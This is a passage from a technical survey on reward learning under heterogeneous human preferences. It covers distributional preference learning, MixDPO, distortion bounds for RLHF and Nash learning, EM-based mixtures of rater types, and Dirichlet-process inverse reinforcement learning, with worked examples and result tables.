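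Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the sample left too little data for each type, or that the algorithm got stuck at poor solutions. Five votes are also very few for assigning a rater to a type when each type has 2,880 weights. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using types to estimate an average from short records. It is much weaker evidence against using them when records are longer, or when developers want to give different people different replies.

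The sign estimator fails when tastes are strongly skewed. In the earlier example where an option is worth −3 to 30 percent of people, the option narrowly wins the vote but lowers average utility. The sign estimator follows the majority and gets the sign wrong, as the pooled model does. The two methods always agree when there are only two options, so the sign estimator would not help the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. With three or more replies, skewed tastes can also produce circular majorities, where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. No reward function can match all three majorities. A developer who saw such a circle would know that tastes were skewed, but could not tell this from the vote totals with only two options.

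### A range of utilities for each reply

A developer might prefer to know where people disagree before deciding what to do about it. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each reply a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a) for each reply, and treats utility as normally distributed. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

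−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The fraction divides the expected lead of a over b by the standard deviation of that lead, so Φ gives the probability that a comes out ahead. If a reply's results against others are less consistent than its mean would suggest, the fit improves by widening its distribution. A second, categorical version drops the normal shape and spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility levels.

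In the simulation where options from 0.8 upward divide the population, the method correctly gave those options wide distributions and the rest narrow ones. For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the disagreement with a version of the r-squared from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

The numerator measures how much the means vary from reply to reply, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within a reply. An r² near 1 means the text of a reply explains nearly all the variation in its utility, while a low r² means hidden context explains a large part. The spread within a reply would remain even with unlimited data, so it is not a margin of error.

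They tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. These instructions become hidden context when the two parts of the dataset are combined. But the original prompts revealed which instruction applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behavior. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective, then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, an open language model.

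| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but there is no universal cutoff for r². An r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from single-objective data in the other. A developer would need a comparison dataset to judge whether a particular r² is low.

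The researchers also tried risk-averse scoring, which ranks each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. On 187 pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply, the ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the unsafe one 25 percent of the time. The categorical model did so 32 percent of the time when it used the mean, but risk-averse scoring cut this to 13 percent by penalizing replies on which the two objectives disagreed. With either scoring rule, the categorical model picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

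That penalty makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger. But advice about the Pell Grant also divides people, and scoring it by its worst outcomes would probably lower its ranking further.

The method handles raters' lasting tastes poorly because it draws the utilities of the two replies independently. Suppose raters disagree about brevity but agree on which of two short replies is more accurate. The model can fit the split between short and long replies only with wide utility distributions, which also make it predict inconsistent votes between the two short ones. Like the pooled model, it can't distinguish firm, opposed tastes from indifference. A low r² may come from rater types, unclear instructions or carelessness.

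### One reward with different sensitivities

A narrower assumption is that people agree about which replies are better and differ only in how reliably they choose them. The probability of preferring a to b is then

σ(κ[r(a) − r(b)])

with one reward function r for everyone and a sensitivity κ that varies. A rater with a high κ almost always picks the reply with the higher reward, and a rater with κ near zero picks at random. As with the −3 in the earlier example, a high κ can reflect strong feelings or careful work.

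Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat κ as a random draw. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In DPO, the reward of a reply is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was, and κ is a constant, here 0.1. MixDPO learns a distribution for κ along with the language model. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

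−log E_κ[σ(κ[r(a) − r(b)])]

Economists call this a random-coefficient or mixed logit. In a typical application, each traveler has their own coefficients for cost, time and comfort, drawn from a population distribution. MixDPO has a single, always positive random coefficient that multiplies the whole reward. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their raters can therefore disagree about how much better one reply is than another, but not about what makes it better.

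They tried a log-normal distribution for κ, averaging over 16 random draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. GPT-4-Turbo then judged how often each trained model's replies beat those of the model before preference training. The datasets were PRISM, which has about 1,500 raters from 75 countries; the English part of Community Alignment, which collects value-laden judgments across cultures; and HH-RLHF. The table gives the win rates in percent for two small language models:

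| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains but lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. The paper reports that the learned variance of κ fell quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on the two more diverse datasets. It interprets this variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset.

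The formula doesn't support that interpretation by itself. MixDPO averages over κ separately for each comparison, so it doesn't hold a rater's sensitivity fixed across votes. The average of many logistic curves is another S-shaped curve, steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends than a logistic curve fitted to the same votes. If every rater followed that one curve, the data would look the same. The flatter ends do help in practice, because a vote that contradicts a large difference in reward adds less to the loss than it would under DPO, so stray votes distort the fit less.

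Developers who have information about their raters can estimate κ from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models κ as a function of recorded context, such as age or gender, and alternates between updating the reward and updating this function. Two raters with the same recorded context get the same κ, so the method needs no identifiers. One part of the function has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise doubling every κ and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would reversing the sign of both.

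The sign matters because this model, unlike MixDPO, allows κ to be negative. The paper describes raters with zero or negative κ as non-expert or even adversarial. Suppose older raters like short replies as strongly as younger raters like long ones. The model can fit their votes with a reward for brevity and a negative κ for younger raters, or with a reward for length and a negative κ for older raters. The part of the function fixed in advance would determine which group counts as expert, so a group with different but reasonable tastes could end up looking irrational.

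If every κ really is positive, correcting for it has limited benefit. All raters then rank the replies in the same order, so the reply with the higher reward also has the higher Borda count, and the pooled model gets the order right with unlimited data. The correction can still help with a small dataset by giving more weight to reliable raters.

### What comparisons leave out

No change to the fitting procedure can solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank replies by average utility. Suppose reply a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. If people always pick the reply they like better, b wins exactly half the votes in both populations.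 Any fixed procedure must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Rater identifiers wouldn't help, because asking each rater again would produce the same votes.

Inconsistent choices make this example easier. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities, b wins 61 percent of the votes in the first population and 39 percent in the second, because people who care more choose more consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a developer can still lose when everyone chooses this way. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same sensitivity κ.

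Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It takes the worst case over all populations and assumes unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. When developers limit how far the trained model can drift from the starting model, distortion compares the method's policy with the best policy within the same limit.

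The bounds depend on the quantity

D = κ / (4σ(κ) − 2)

which is about κ/2 when κ is large. If people choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

| Method | No limit on drift | Worst case with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Exactly D | Exactly D |
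| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Grows at least exponentially with κ |

The bound for all methods, including the sign estimator, comes from a population whose votes split evenly between any two replies. Suppose κ is 4.6 and 2.3 percent of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7 percent value the special reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group votes for the special reply almost every time, which exactly offsets the large group's slight tendency to vote against it. The special reply has an average utility of 0.023 and the others have just under 0.01, a ratio of 2.34, but the votes can't be used to identify it, and a guess among many replies will almost always miss it.

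Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, reaches the bound without fitting a reward function. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, aiming for replies that raters prefer to the other player's. It outputs an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any policy within the drift limit.

That includes the policy with the highest average utility, and Gölz and colleagues turn this fact into a guarantee. They show that the rate p(a, b) at which a beats b satisfies

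p(a, b) − ½ ≤ (κ/4) ū(a) − (σ(κ) − ½) ū(b)

because the logistic curve is never steeper than it is at zero and flattens toward the ends. Now let a come from the Nash policy and b from the best policy. The left side is then at least zero on average, so the best policy's average utility is at most (κ/4)/(σ(κ) − ½) times that of the Nash policy, and this ratio equals D.

Without a drift limit, RLHF's distortion can approach or exceed κ when κ is large, which is about twice the distortion of Nash learning. At κ = 4.6, the upper bound D² is about 5.5. The exponential result uses a population where most comparisons involve a popular reply c that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model ranks the other replies mainly by how often they beat c, but the drift limit forces the trained model to choose among those others, and it picks one that is far worse on average. If the sampling of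 one reply in a pair depends on the other, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any κ. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do with a drift limit when the compared replies come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice.

These ratios can also overstate the loss. In the coin-toss population, the developer loses only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio is large because both averages are close to zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would leave the votes unchanged but reduce the ratio to about 1.01.

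If each person in the coin-toss population gives several comparisons, a method that keeps each person's votes together could find the special reply, because a few people pick it almost every time they see it, while the others turn it down slightly more often than not. RLHF and Nash learning would still miss it because they use only the totals for each pair, and Gölz and colleagues prove that D remains a lower bound for both.

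## Sorting demonstrators into a fixed number of types

If each choice is labeled with an identifier for the person who made it, an analyst can set a small number of types, K, fit a reward function to each type, and estimate which type each person probably belongs to.

With a few types, a developer can learn a lot about a person from very little data. Other raters of the same type have already supplied the data for the reward function's weights, so the developer only has to work out which of the few existing functions suits that person. Types can also make personalization more practical. Fine-tuning a language model for every user may be impractical, but a developer could fine-tune one for each cluster of users, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

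A handful of reward functions is also easier to understand than a thousand slightly different ones. An analyst can look at three and report, for example, that most drivers like fast roads. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend types as an approximation that is standard in economics, psychometrics and recommender systems, makes results easier to interpret, and works with limited data.

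### EM for demonstrations

Fitting such a model is difficult because the types and the rewards are both unknown, and estimating either depends on the other. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could estimate each type's reward if the analyst knew every demonstrator's type, and Bayes' rule would give each demonstrator's type probabilities if the rewards were known. The EM algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems.

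Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, brought this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm begins with random reward weights θₖ and random shares wₖ for the K types. It computes each type's softmax policy πₖ by solving the Markov decision process with that type's rewards. The first update, called the E step, then computes the type probabilities:

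γᵢₖ = wₖ ∏ₜ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / Σₗ wₗ ∏ₜ πₗ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

The second update, the M step, uses these probabilities to re-estimate the shares and the rewards:

wₖ ← (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢₖ

θₖ ← the weights that maximize Σᵢ γᵢₖ Σₜ log πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here N is the number of demonstrators. The last line is ordinary maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, except that each demonstrator's record is weighted by the probability that the demonstrator belongs to type k. The algorithm then recomputes the policies and repeats both steps.

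To see why this makes progress, write pᵢₖ for the product of choice probabilities in person i's record under type k. Because the logarithm is concave,

log Σₖ wₖ pᵢₖ ≥ Σₖ γᵢₖ log(wₖ pᵢₖ / γᵢₖ)

for any weights γᵢₖ that add up to one, and the two sides are equal when the weights are the type probabilities. The E step makes the sides equal. The M step raises the right side, so the left side, which is the log-likelihood we care about, must rise at least as much. No complete round can lower the likelihood, but nothing in the argument guarantees that the algorithm will reach the highest possible value.

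One update is easy to do by hand. Suppose a rater has given three answers. Type A's reward function gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and type B's gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 for A and 0.06 for B. If the types are equally common, the chance that the rater belongs to type A is

0.5 × 0.336 / (0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.85

If only 20 percent of people belong to type A, the chance falls to

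0.2 × 0.336 / (0.2 × 0.336 + 0.8 × 0.06) ≈ 0.58

In the M step, the analyst would weight this rater's answers by 0.58 when refitting A's reward and by 0.42 when refitting B's.

### Experiments with demonstrators

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues let each trajectory have its own type, because the same driver may drive carefully to the store one day and rush to a meeting the next. For types to describe people instead, an analyst has to multiply the probabilities over all of a person's trajectories, as in the formulas above when i stands for a person.

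Their first test of the method used a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert avoided the puddles and supplied five trajectories, and another ignored them and supplied seven. After one round, the algorithm had separated the clear cases. It gave one ambiguous trajectory a 30 percent chance of coming from the expert who avoided puddles, which is sensible because an expert who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by chance. The researchers had set K to 5, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies of them.

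A second test used a simulated highway. A person drove in four styles: avoiding both collisions and the roadside, avoiding only collisions, hitting every car while staying on the road, and hitting every car without trying to avoid the roadside. The researchers ran EM with six types on the unlabeled drives. They then gave the system a new drive in the second style and had it drive well by that style's standards.

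For this last step, they computed the type probabilities for the new drive and averaged the types' rewards with those probabilities as weights. A policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The best policy for the averaged reward is therefore also the best bet when the type is uncertain. (This does put all the types' rewards on one scale, so a type whose members choose more consistently has larger rewards and more influence.)

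The EM approach produced better driving than a system that learned only from the new drive or one that pooled all the drives as if they came from a single expert. Pooling could be expected to do badly here, since half of the styles sought out the collisions that the other half avoided. The drives also came from one person acting out four instructions, which makes them much easier to sort than drives from many ordinary drivers.

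Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied EM to students acting on their own preferences while using a probability tutor. They chose whether to solve each problem alone, solve it with the tutor, or study a worked solution. Islam kept the 53 of 128 students whose test results had risen relative to their classmates' or stayed high, and fitted policies to their choices with a method that needs no model of the environment. In cross-validation, a version with four types predicted 79.5 percent of choices correctly, compared with 73.7 percent for a single reward function. When Islam trained on 24 students from one semester and tested on 29 from the next, the four-type version predicted 74.5 percent correctly and the single reward function 66.9 percent.

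These gains suggest that the students differed in ways that matter for prediction. A good fit with four types is weaker evidence that there are four kinds of student, as with economists' mixtures. The four groups didn't differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or training time, though Islam had selected only successful students.

### EM for comparisons

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted EM to language models. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, uses DPO to train K copies of a language model, so that each type k has its own policy πₖ. As in ordinary DPO, type k's reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

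rₖ(x, y) = β log[πₖ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant, which they set to 0.1. The probability that a rater of type k picks y from a set of replies is

Pₖ(y | x) = exp(rₖ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(rₖ(x, y′))

With two replies, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. (The paper's summary of the algorithm leaves out β, but its derivation includes it.) If rater i picked reply yᵢⱼ in comparison j, the E step is

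γᵢₖ = wₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ) / Σₗ wₗ ∏ⱼ Pₗ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ)

and the M step is

wₖ ← (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢₖ

πₖ ← the policy that maximizes Σᵢ γᵢₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ)

The policy update is ordinary DPO with a weight on each rater, so a developer who already has DPO code needs to add little more than the type probabilities.

The E step assumes that raters of every type see the same mix of prompts, so the probability of seeing a prompt cancels from the numerator and denominator. The assumption is reasonable when the developer assigns prompts at random. If raters write their own prompts, people who want different things may also ask different questions, and the formula would then misstate their type probabilities.

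### Whole people and single answers

Like the panel likelihood, EM-DPO multiplies over a person's answers before it sums over types. The MaxMin-RLHF method also fits a mixture of rewards, but the likelihood that Chakraborty and colleagues write down for it reverses the order:

∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ)

This formula mixes over single comparisons. In the worked example with equal shares, it would give the same rater three different probabilities of belonging to type A: 0.73 from the first answer, 0.64 from the second and 0.55 from the third. It would never combine the evidence from separate answers to reach 0.85, however many answers the rater gave.

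The algorithm doesn't have this problem. For each rater, it multiplies the probabilities of all that rater's answers under each type and assigns the rater to the type with the largest product. It then refits each type's reward to the raters assigned to it. Unlike the written likelihood, this requires a record of which answers came from the same rater.

Assigning each person entirely to one type is called hard assignment, and dividing a person among types by probability is called soft assignment. Park and colleagues also use hard assignment, choosing reward functions to maximize

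Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ)

Hard assignment takes less computation because each rater's data trains one model instead of K, but the version in MaxMin-RLHF doesn't account for how common the types are. In the worked example, it would put the rater in type A even if A made up only 10 percent of people, although the probability that the rater is type B would then be 0.62.

With short records, hard assignment also exaggerates the differences between types. Suppose each rater judges three pairs, each with a short and a long reply, by tossing a coin. Hard assignment with two types can put everyone with two or three short picks in one group and everyone else in the other. The first group picked the short reply 75 percent of the time and the second picked it 25 percent of the time, so refitting leaves everyone in the same group. The algorithm then stops, having split people with no preferences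 into two opposed types. With enough raters, the mixture likelihood would be highest when both types pick the short reply 50 percent of the time.

The difference between hard and soft assignment shrinks as records get longer, because most type probabilities approach 0 or 1. Chidambaram and colleagues cite stronger theoretical guarantees as a reason to prefer soft assignment.

### Four countries' opinions

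To test EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of polling results on politics, religion, economics and other topics. They simulated 1,500 raters, of whom 15 percent came from Britain, 20 percent from Indonesia, 30 percent from Mexico and 35 percent from Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions. For each question, the researchers drew the answer from the polling results for the rater's country and picked another option at random as the rejected one. For example, a simulated Mexican rater had an 84 percent chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers.

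They trained four copies of Mistral 7B, an open language model, without telling the algorithm which country each person came from. For comparison, they trained a single model on everyone's data and a set of models on data where each person's country was known. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. The margin is the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers.

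| Country | Margin, single model | Margin, EM-DPO | Margin, known countries | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, EM-DPO | Accuracy, known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.613 | 0.853 | 0.733 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Indonesia | 1.139 | 1.474 | 1.302 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Mexico | 1.187 | 1.558 | 1.233 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| Pakistan | 1.187 | 1.617 | 1.183 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.779 |

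EM-DPO had the largest margin in every country. Its accuracy was higher than the single model's in Britain and Pakistan but lower in Indonesia and Mexico. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0 percent for the single model, 73.5 percent for EM-DPO and 74.0 percent when the countries were known. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is nearly 3 points, about as large as the biggest gain over the single model.

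Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO achieved larger margins than sorting by known country because it found structure within the countries. But a model can separate two answers more strongly, which gives a larger margin, without ordering more pairs correctly. The gap in accuracy between using one model and using the known countries was also small, so even perfect sorting by country could have improved accuracy only slightly. The most popular answers may often have been the same in all four countries.

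The scoring favors methods with several models, because for each country the researchers reported the model with the highest margin on that country's test data. The test therefore doesn't show whether EM-DPO could choose the right model for a new user. A simpler method, which grouped raters by the text of their preferred answers, reached an average accuracy of 73.3 percent with only two groups.

The simulated raters were also unusually easy to describe with types, because simulated raters from Mexico, for example, differed from one another only by chance, as the mixture assumes. Real Mexicans may have lasting disagreements about religion and politics.

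### Getting stuck

EM improves an initial guess, but from some guesses it cannot separate the types. If all K models start identical, they explain any given rater's data equally well. Each rater's type probabilities then equal the shares, all the models receive the same update, and they stay identical. EM-DPO starts with K copies of one model and equal shares, so without another step only random variation in training could separate them. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore assign raters to initial groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. They still list sensitivity to starting values as a limitation.

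Random starting values avoid this problem but can lead to others. With three true types, for instance, EM may merge two of them and split the third in two. If small adjustments to the rewards don't improve this solution, the algorithm stops there.

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposes a better way to initialize EM for demonstrations. It adds up the features of each trajectory, such as the distance driven on highways, and clusters the trajectories by these totals. The cluster sizes determine the initial share of each type. The initial rewards come either from fitting an ordinary reward function to each cluster or, with less computation, from using the cluster's average features as reward weights. EM then refines these shares and rewards.

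They tested this in a simulated world where travelers cross a grid with lanes of different materials. There were three types, each of which preferred one material, and 100 unlabeled trajectories. The table shows averages over 100 randomly generated grids, and lower is better in every column:

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
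| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Known types, no EM | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The grouping error is 0 for a perfect sorting and about 1 for a random one. The reward error is how much reward people would lose if someone acted on the learned reward functions, after matching these to the true ones as favorably as possible. Random starts gave almost the same likelihood as clustered starts but nearly twice the reward error. An analyst who ran EM once and got a good likelihood could not tell from it that the rewards were wrong, and comparing the likelihoods of several runs might not reveal it either.

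Snoswell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the version that uses average features. If the types' typical trajectories form separate clusters, the total change in a trajectory's type probabilities in the next round of EM is, on average, at most

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1)

where δ is the largest share of atypical or misplaced trajectories in any cluster and B grows exponentially with the gap between the clusters. With two types, perfect clustering and B = 99, the bound is 0.02. The paper calls such a starting point near-optimal, but the bound measures how little EM would change it, and EM would also leave a poor local solution almost unchanged. The reassurance comes from the assumption that the clustering was mostly right in the first place.

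That assumption is harder to justify for chatbot raters. A driver's route directly shows what the driver was willing to put up with, but the text of a rater's preferred replies depends heavily on which prompts the rater saw. Unless each rater has judged many prompts, clustering raters by that text may group them by the topics of their prompts instead of by their preferences.

Snoswell and colleagues applied their clustering method to taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a map with 292,604 road segments. Starting from clusters with fitted rewards cut the average training time from 198 to 68 minutes, but the final fit was about the same as with random starts. Starting from average features saved no time, which they attribute to poorly separated clusters. They report that 85 to 90 percent of drivers preferred higher speed limits, but their model sorts trips rather than drivers, so the percentage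 describes trips. One driver could appear in several types because, as they note, drivers may change routes when a passenger wants to save money or time.

### Cost and small types

EM multiplies the computation in a procedure that already requires a lot of it. As *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) notes, inverse reinforcement learning requires solving a reinforcement learning problem many times, and EM repeats this for each type in each round. For EM-DPO, memory grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least that fast. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so four types and five rounds would need 20 runs, which would take around five hours one after another.

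Analysts can reduce computation by stopping each M step early. In the taxi study, Snoswell and colleagues limited each M step to 50 evaluations of the objective, which is safe as long as each round still improves the fit. Types can also share most of their parameters. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), all types share a neural network that turns the features of a situation into a smaller set of reward features, and each type has its own final part that converts those into rewards. Sharing also helps when data is scarce, since every demonstrator's data helps train the shared network.

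Scarce data causes the most trouble for rare types. Snoswell and colleagues found that their method worked well with types of unequal size, but only tested this in simulations where the types had clearly different goals. In Islam's data on real students, the smallest type had four members. When Islam trained on a single semester, the algorithm divided 24 students into five types, two of which had two members each. The reward functions for those two types may mostly reflect the quirks of individual students.

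EM also needs longer records to identify members of a rare type, so it identifies them last. In the worked example, the same three answers gave an 85 percent chance of type A when A was common and 58 percent when it was not. Requiring more evidence for a rarer type is correct on average.

### Choosing K

An analyst can't use the likelihood on the training data to decide when to stop adding types. An additional type can always duplicate an existing one, as three of the five did in the puddle experiment, so the best achievable likelihood never falls as K rises. Duplicates do little harm to predictions if the analyst adds their shares together, but they make the count of types too high.

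Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on users' total loss. One part of the bound grows with K, because each additional reward function needs data. This part falls as each person supplies more comparisons, but recruiting more people doesn't reduce it, because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. Another part measures how far people's preferences are from those of their cluster, and it shrinks as the clusters become narrower. An upper bound can't identify the best K for a particular dataset, but this one fits the earlier finding of Aouad and colleagues that, with only five votes per rater, two types worked better than three or five.

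In practice, analysts try several values for the number of types. Snoswell and colleagues suggest choosing by cross-validation or the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each additional parameter. Islam added types until one was empty or the likelihood barely improved. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types because margins on validation data peaked there or rose only slightly afterwards, while accuracy showed no trend. They had separate validation data from each true group, which a developer wouldn't have if the groups were hidden. The same procedure also selected four types for a second dataset, which they had built from three personalities.

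Some researchers don't fix the number of types, K, in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a prior distribution that allows new types to appear when the existing ones explain a demonstration poorly.

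## Letting the data set the number of types

An analyst who fixes the number of types in advance has to guess how many there are. If the guess is too low, the model groups people with different rewards into one type, and if it is too high, each type has little data. Even a good guess can become wrong, because the next demonstrator may want something that nobody in the data wanted. A model with a fixed set of types can only treat that person as a member of an existing type or a blend of several.

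Choi and Kim's method groups the demonstrations and fits a reward to each group at the same time, and the number of groups can change during fitting. They reject the alternative of fitting a separate reward to every demonstration and then grouping the results, because a single demonstration often contains too little information to determine a reward.

### The seating rule

The prior that makes this possible is the Dirichlet process. Imagine that demonstrations arrive one at a time and that n of them are already in groups, with nₖ in group k. The next one joins a group according to this rule:

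P(join group k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(start a new group) = α / (n + α)

The constant α, called the concentration, controls how readily new groups form. If α is 1 and ten demonstrations are in groups of 6 and 4, the eleventh joins the larger group with probability 6/11, the smaller one with probability 4/11, and starts a new group with probability 1/11. Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after diners who choose a table with probability proportional to the number already sitting there.

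The rule doesn't assume that people copy each other. It comes from an ordinary mixture with K types whose unknown shares have a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for numbers that add up to one. If its parameters are all α/K, the next demonstration belongs to type k with probability

(nₖ + α/K) / (n + α)

As K grows without limit, the term α/K goes to zero for every type that already has members. Each empty type becomes very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability approaches α / (n + α), the chance of a new group.

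The expected number of groups is the sum of each demonstration's chance of starting a new one. For α = 1 this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., or about 2.9 groups after 10 demonstrations, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million. For α = 3, the expected number after 1,000 demonstrations is about 18. The number grows roughly as α log n and never levels off, so the prior always gives some probability to an unseen type.

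The probability of a particular grouping doesn't depend on the order in which the demonstrations arrive. An algorithm can therefore take any demonstration out of its group, treat it as the last to arrive, and assign it to a group again.

### Choi and Kim's method

Choi and Kim give each group its own reward function. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and in one version of the model the weights come from independent normal distributions. The likelihood of a demonstration is again a product of softmax choice probabilities, but here Q is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally.

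The seating rule and this likelihood together give the probability that a demonstration belongs to each existing group or to a new one. Suppose a new demonstration has probability 0.001 under the reward of the group of 6, 0.002 under the reward of the group of 4, and 0.03 on average over rewards drawn from the prior. Multiplying these by 6, 4 and 1 gives 0.006, 0.008 and 0.03, so the demonstration has a 68 percent chance of belonging to a new group, because neither existing group explains it well enough to make up the difference with its size.

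That average over all possible rewards is hard to compute, so Choi and Kim use a sampling method, Metropolis–Hastings, that avoids it. Each round has two steps:

1. For each demonstration, the algorithm proposes a group using the seating rule. If the proposal is a new group, it draws a reward for that group from the prior. It accepts the move if the proposed reward explains the demonstration better than the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
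2. For each group, the algorithm moves the reward a small distance in the direction that improves the fit, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a similar test.

After many rounds, the algorithm visits each combination of groups and rewards roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. This gives the analyst a distribution over the number of groups as well as over the rewards. A later demonstration can also start a new group, which the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues doesn't allow. Both methods sort trajectories rather than people into groups.

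Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three driving styles. In two styles, the driver avoided collisions and preferred high speed, in the left lane for one style and the right lane for the other. In the third, the driver went slowly and tried to hit other cars. There were three unlabeled drives per style. The table shows averages over ten datasets. The loss is how much reward a driver would lose if someone planned with the learned reward instead of the true one.

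| Method | Groups found | Loss, original drives | Loss, new drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each drive | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the researchers gave it the correct number of types. It often merged two styles and got stuck, and the spare types in the six-type version seem to have helped it escape. Some of the Dirichlet process's advantage may come from a better search rather than from not having to know the number of types. The loss of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57, so ten datasets are too few to show a reliable difference from 0.35.

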